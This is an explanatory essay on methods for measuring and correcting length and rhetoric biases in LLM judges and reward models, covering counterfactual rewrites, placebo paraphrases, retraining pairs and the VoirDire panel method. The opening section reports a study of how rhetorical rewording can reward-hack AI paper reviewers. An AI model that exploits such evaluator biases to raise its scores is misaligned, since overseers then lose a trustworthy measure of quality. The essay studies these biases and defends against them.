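*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* offers indirect evidence that the same change in wording affects scores by different amounts at different points on a scale. Two language models rewrote 120 submissions to ICLR 2026 in opposing directions on six aspects of rhetoric, such as how strongly a paper presents its evidence, and five models reviewed the 4,200 resulting manuscripts. After rewriting, low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. Noise alone would produce some of this, since an unusually low score tends to rise on a second review. But the difference between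 opposing versions was clearest for papers in the middle of the range, which noise in the original score explains less easily. This result is consistent with a scale that compresses differences at both ends, but it does not show that additivity fails, because RATE allows the value of a property to vary with fixed features such as a paper's topic.

A direct test of additivity would take little work. A script could plant the same number of typos in copies of both rewrites, and the judge would score all four texts. If the gap between long and short is the same with typos as without them, additivity holds at least for typos. Reber and colleagues planted typos in the original reviews, which tests whether the rewriter's corrections cancel, but not whether typos change the effect of the property under study on the score.

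Reber and colleagues call their assumptions "merely sufficient" and say that their theorem only establishes that the approach can work in some situations. They do not claim that the assumptions describe real rewriters. The estimate may still be right when an assumption fails, if two errors offset each other, but the theorem gives no way to tell when this has happened.

### Whether "longer" names a single change

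A deeper objection would remain even if the rewriting were better. For tests of length, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else". No rewrite can satisfy that literally, and a judge may respond differently to a repeated sentence than to an added explanation.

Suppose a judge subtracts 0.3 points for repetition and adds 0.5 for explanation. A rewriter that repeats half the time and explains half the time gives an average effect of +0.1. One that repeats nine times in ten and explains otherwise gives −0.22. The judge is the same in both experiments and both calculations are correct, yet one experimenter would report a small preference for length and the other a dislike of it.

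Instructions used in practice differ this much. CALM asks for sentences that are relevant but redundant. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, asks the rewriter to "add more explanation", detail each step and include more context, without changing the final answer. It used school mathematics problems and measured how often reward models chose a correct solution over an incorrect one. One model based on Llama did so 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did better with verbose correct solutions, choosing them 83.7% of the time, compared with 49.5% for concise ones. These results show how the models respond to worked-out explanations, but little about how they respond to empty padding. The added steps may also have contained errors that a good model should penalize.

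Reber and colleagues reply that ambiguity in interventions is "unavoidable in causal inference", citing the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. In medicine, for example, the effect of losing ten kilograms depends on whether the patient dieted, exercised or fell ill, yet researchers still study weight loss. Reber and colleagues add that with a rewriting instruction, the experimenter at least states in plain language what they are trying to change, but concede that the quality of a rewrite is subjective and has no ground truth.

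This is a good defense of the method, and it supports the conclusion that a judge rewards what GPT-4o does when told to write more. But it doesn't justify calling the result the judge's verbosity bias without naming the instruction and the rewriter. The double rewrite adds another difficulty, because the shortening should reverse the lengthening. If GPT-4o adds examples when lengthening and cuts hedges when shortening, the two texts differ in both examples and hedges, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a single change.

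The obvious remedy is to test each way of lengthening an answer separately and report the results side by side. The fixed padding string of Yang and colleagues and the repeated lists of Zheng and colleagues each lengthen answers in only one way, which makes their results easier to interpret but harder to generalize.

### Other ways to control for the rewriter

The alternatives to a second rewrite differ greatly in how far researchers have tested them.

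| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| same-length paraphrase | tested in correcting reward models; a proposal as a placebo in padding experiments |
| several rewriters | tested for rhetoric in research papers; a proposal for length |
| padding written by people | a proposal |
| training pairs that separate length from content | tested in retraining reward models |
| single rewrites with automatic checks | tested in combining panels of judges |

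A same-length paraphrase works like a placebo, as the matched rewrites in *BiasReducer* do. For the short answer in the worked example, comparing the paraphrase with the lengthened version gives the correct 0.2, because no detail is lost to shortening. The paraphrase does not help when the original is long. It scores 5.8 and the shortened version scores 5.3, so the estimate is again 0.5.

A placebo must also resemble the treatment, but a rewriter told to keep the length may change much less of the text than the treatment does. Shin and Sala print two rewrites that Llama-3.1-8B made of the same restaurant review. When told to stay close to the original length, the model changed "It's a nice open floor plan" to "The open floor plan is nice" and left almost everything else alone. When told to be concise, it reworded every sentence. Subtracting the effect of the lighter edit would leave most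 of the heavier edit's side effects in the estimate. Experimenters should therefore compare how many words each rewrite changed before using one as a placebo for the other.

The study of rhetoric in research papers found that the rewriter mainly determined how far apart the opposing versions were, while the reviewer determined the size and sign of the effect on scores. If the same holds for length, two experiments with different rewriters could apply treatments of different strength to the same judge. The study also found that repeated rewriting brought diminishing gains, which varied with the combination of models. In RATE, a second rewrite that still adds a little polish would make the effects estimated in the two directions differ, as in the last row of the earlier table, but this error cancels in the average when there are equal numbers of short and long originals.

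Having people write the padding would remove the language model's style from the comparison. Reber and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on sentiment, in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change, for example, how favorably they described the ambiance. But people also correct typos and improve sentences without being asked. In the safest design, the same person would write both the short and the long version, so that the writer's habits appear in both. This would be slow and expensive, and different writers would still disagree about what counts as padding.

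### Training pairs that separate length from content

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses rewrites to retrain reward models. GPT-4o-mini produced two kinds of variant from 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was longer. Content-fixed variants keep the meaning and change the length, for example by inserting or deleting filler. Length-fixed variants keep roughly the same length and change the content, for example by removing a detail or substituting wrong information. Answers are sorted into five length bins, and two answers in the same bin count as equally long.

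To find biased preferences, the researchers had a reward model rank each original pair, then rank it again after each change to the length of one answer. They labelled a pair as length-biased if more than half of these changes reversed the ranking, and 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%) met this criterion. This figure is hard to interpret without a placebo, because a reward model with only a slight preference between two answers may reverse it after any rewording. Same-length paraphrases would have shown how often that happens.

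Suppose the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once GPT-4o-mini had cut A to B's length. The retraining data then include two pairs based on A. One marks B as better than the shortened A, and the other marks the original A as better than an equally long version with worse content.

Losing information does more harm here than in a measurement. If A deserved to beat B because of a detail that the shortening removed, the shortened A really is worse than B. Kim and colleagues nevertheless treat it as equal in content to the original A, and infer that the original was also worse than B. To check whether the meaning survived, they use a classifier built on a sentence-embedding model, which rejected fewer than 1% of the content-fixed variants. Either GPT-4o-mini preserved the meaning very well or the check was lenient, and embeddings are known to miss small changes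 such as "may" becoming "is". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated.

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Average accuracy on RewardBench | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Win rate of a chatbot trained with the reward model | 28.5% | 32.6% |
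| The same win rate, corrected for length | 19.0% | 37.2% |

The first row shows that a strong preference for length is gone. It doesn't show that the model now judges content instead, because guessing would give 50%, and on RewardBench the model was no better than guessing before or after. The chatbots provide better evidence. The one trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers about half as long as those from the one trained with the original, and won more often against the same opponent, Llama-2-7B-chat. A chatbot trained with a competing correction, ODIN, wrote equally short answers but won only 11.3% of the time, so brevity alone cannot explain the gain.

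### Tolerating imperfect rewrites

VoirDire, the method Shin and Sala use to combine a panel of small judges, works from single rewrites, filters out the worst and relies on the rewriter's remaining errors being small rather than cancelling out.

Each answer has a list of scores x, one from each judge. When the judges also score a rewritten version, the change is another list, Δ. VoirDire multiplies every pair of entries in Δ and averages the products over all rewrites, which gives a table G of how strongly the judges moved together. It then adjusts the scores:

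adjusted x = x − α · Gx / λ,

where λ is the size of the strongest pattern in G and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that pattern to remove. A second step chooses weights for the judges so that the combined score still distinguishes between answers but responds little to the rewrites.

Two judges might each score an answer one point higher whenever it is padded. If they give a new answer 8 and 6, full removal (α = 1) subtracts their average of 7 from each score, leaving 1 and −1, which show only how the judges disagree. This removes the effect of padding, but a better answer would presumably raise both scores too, and full removal discards that information as well. VoirDire therefore uses human-labelled examples to choose α. On three of its 12 datasets the best value was zero, so the rewrites affected only the weights there.

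To pass the automatic checks, a language model's rewrite must keep every number and the same count of negations, and it must add no web addresses. A wordier version must also be 1.15 to 2 times as long as the original, and at least 60% of the distinct content words across the two versions must appear in both. A rewrite that keeps every original content word can therefore add two new ones for every three originals and still pass, which is easily enough to introduce a new fact that contains no number.

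The concise version of the restaurant review passed these checks even though it weakened the praise. The customer had written "I love the outside patio", but the rewrite called the patio "nice". The judges had to predict the customer's star rating, so a lower score for the rewrite would have been correct, but VoirDire would have counted it as a bias. Shin and Sala say the checks do not guarantee that a rewrite preserves what the judges are supposed to evaluate.

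The paper also derives an upper limit on the error in the directions that VoirDire identifies as biased. Let s be the size of the weakest pattern that the intended changes produce, and e the size of everything else in G. If e is less than half of s, the error is at most 2e/s, where 0 means the directions are exactly right and 1 means at least one is completely wrong. If e is a tenth of s, for example, the error is at most 0.2. An experimenter can't calculate this limit for real data, because separating e from s requires knowing which rewrites changed the content. Using more rewrites shrinks the part of e that is sampling error, and 32 rewrites of each kind gave better results than 4 or 8 on all 12 datasets. But more rewrites cannot remove the error that comes from rewrites changing the content. In simulations with no sampling error, the directions became less accurate as rewrites changed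 the content more often or more strongly.

To test whether VoirDire removes particular biases, Shin and Sala used existing GPT-4 rewrites of answers to 142 questions. Some rewrites added emojis and other rich formatting, and others added fake references. Ten judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how much the combined score changed, on average, between an original and its rewrite.

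| Method of combining the scores | Rich formatting | Added references |
|---|---|---|
| simple average | 0.506 | 0.325 |
| best existing method | 0.418 | 0.286 |
| VoirDire | 0.304 | 0.234 |

VoirDire reduced the movement by 27.3% and 18.2% compared with the best existing method, which infers shared biases from the original scores alone. A panel that gave every answer the same score would show no movement at all, so a smaller movement is not necessarily an improvement. The accuracy gains on the 12 datasets make it unlikely in general that VoirDire reduces movement just by scoring answers more alike, but this test did not measure accuracy.

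VoirDire also kept 72% to 81% of its improvement on the rich-formatting rewrites after learning only from numbered lists, dividing lines or topic icons. The test did not include padding. Some of the GPT-4 rewrites also expanded the answers, so part of the measured shift may have been a response to length or new content.
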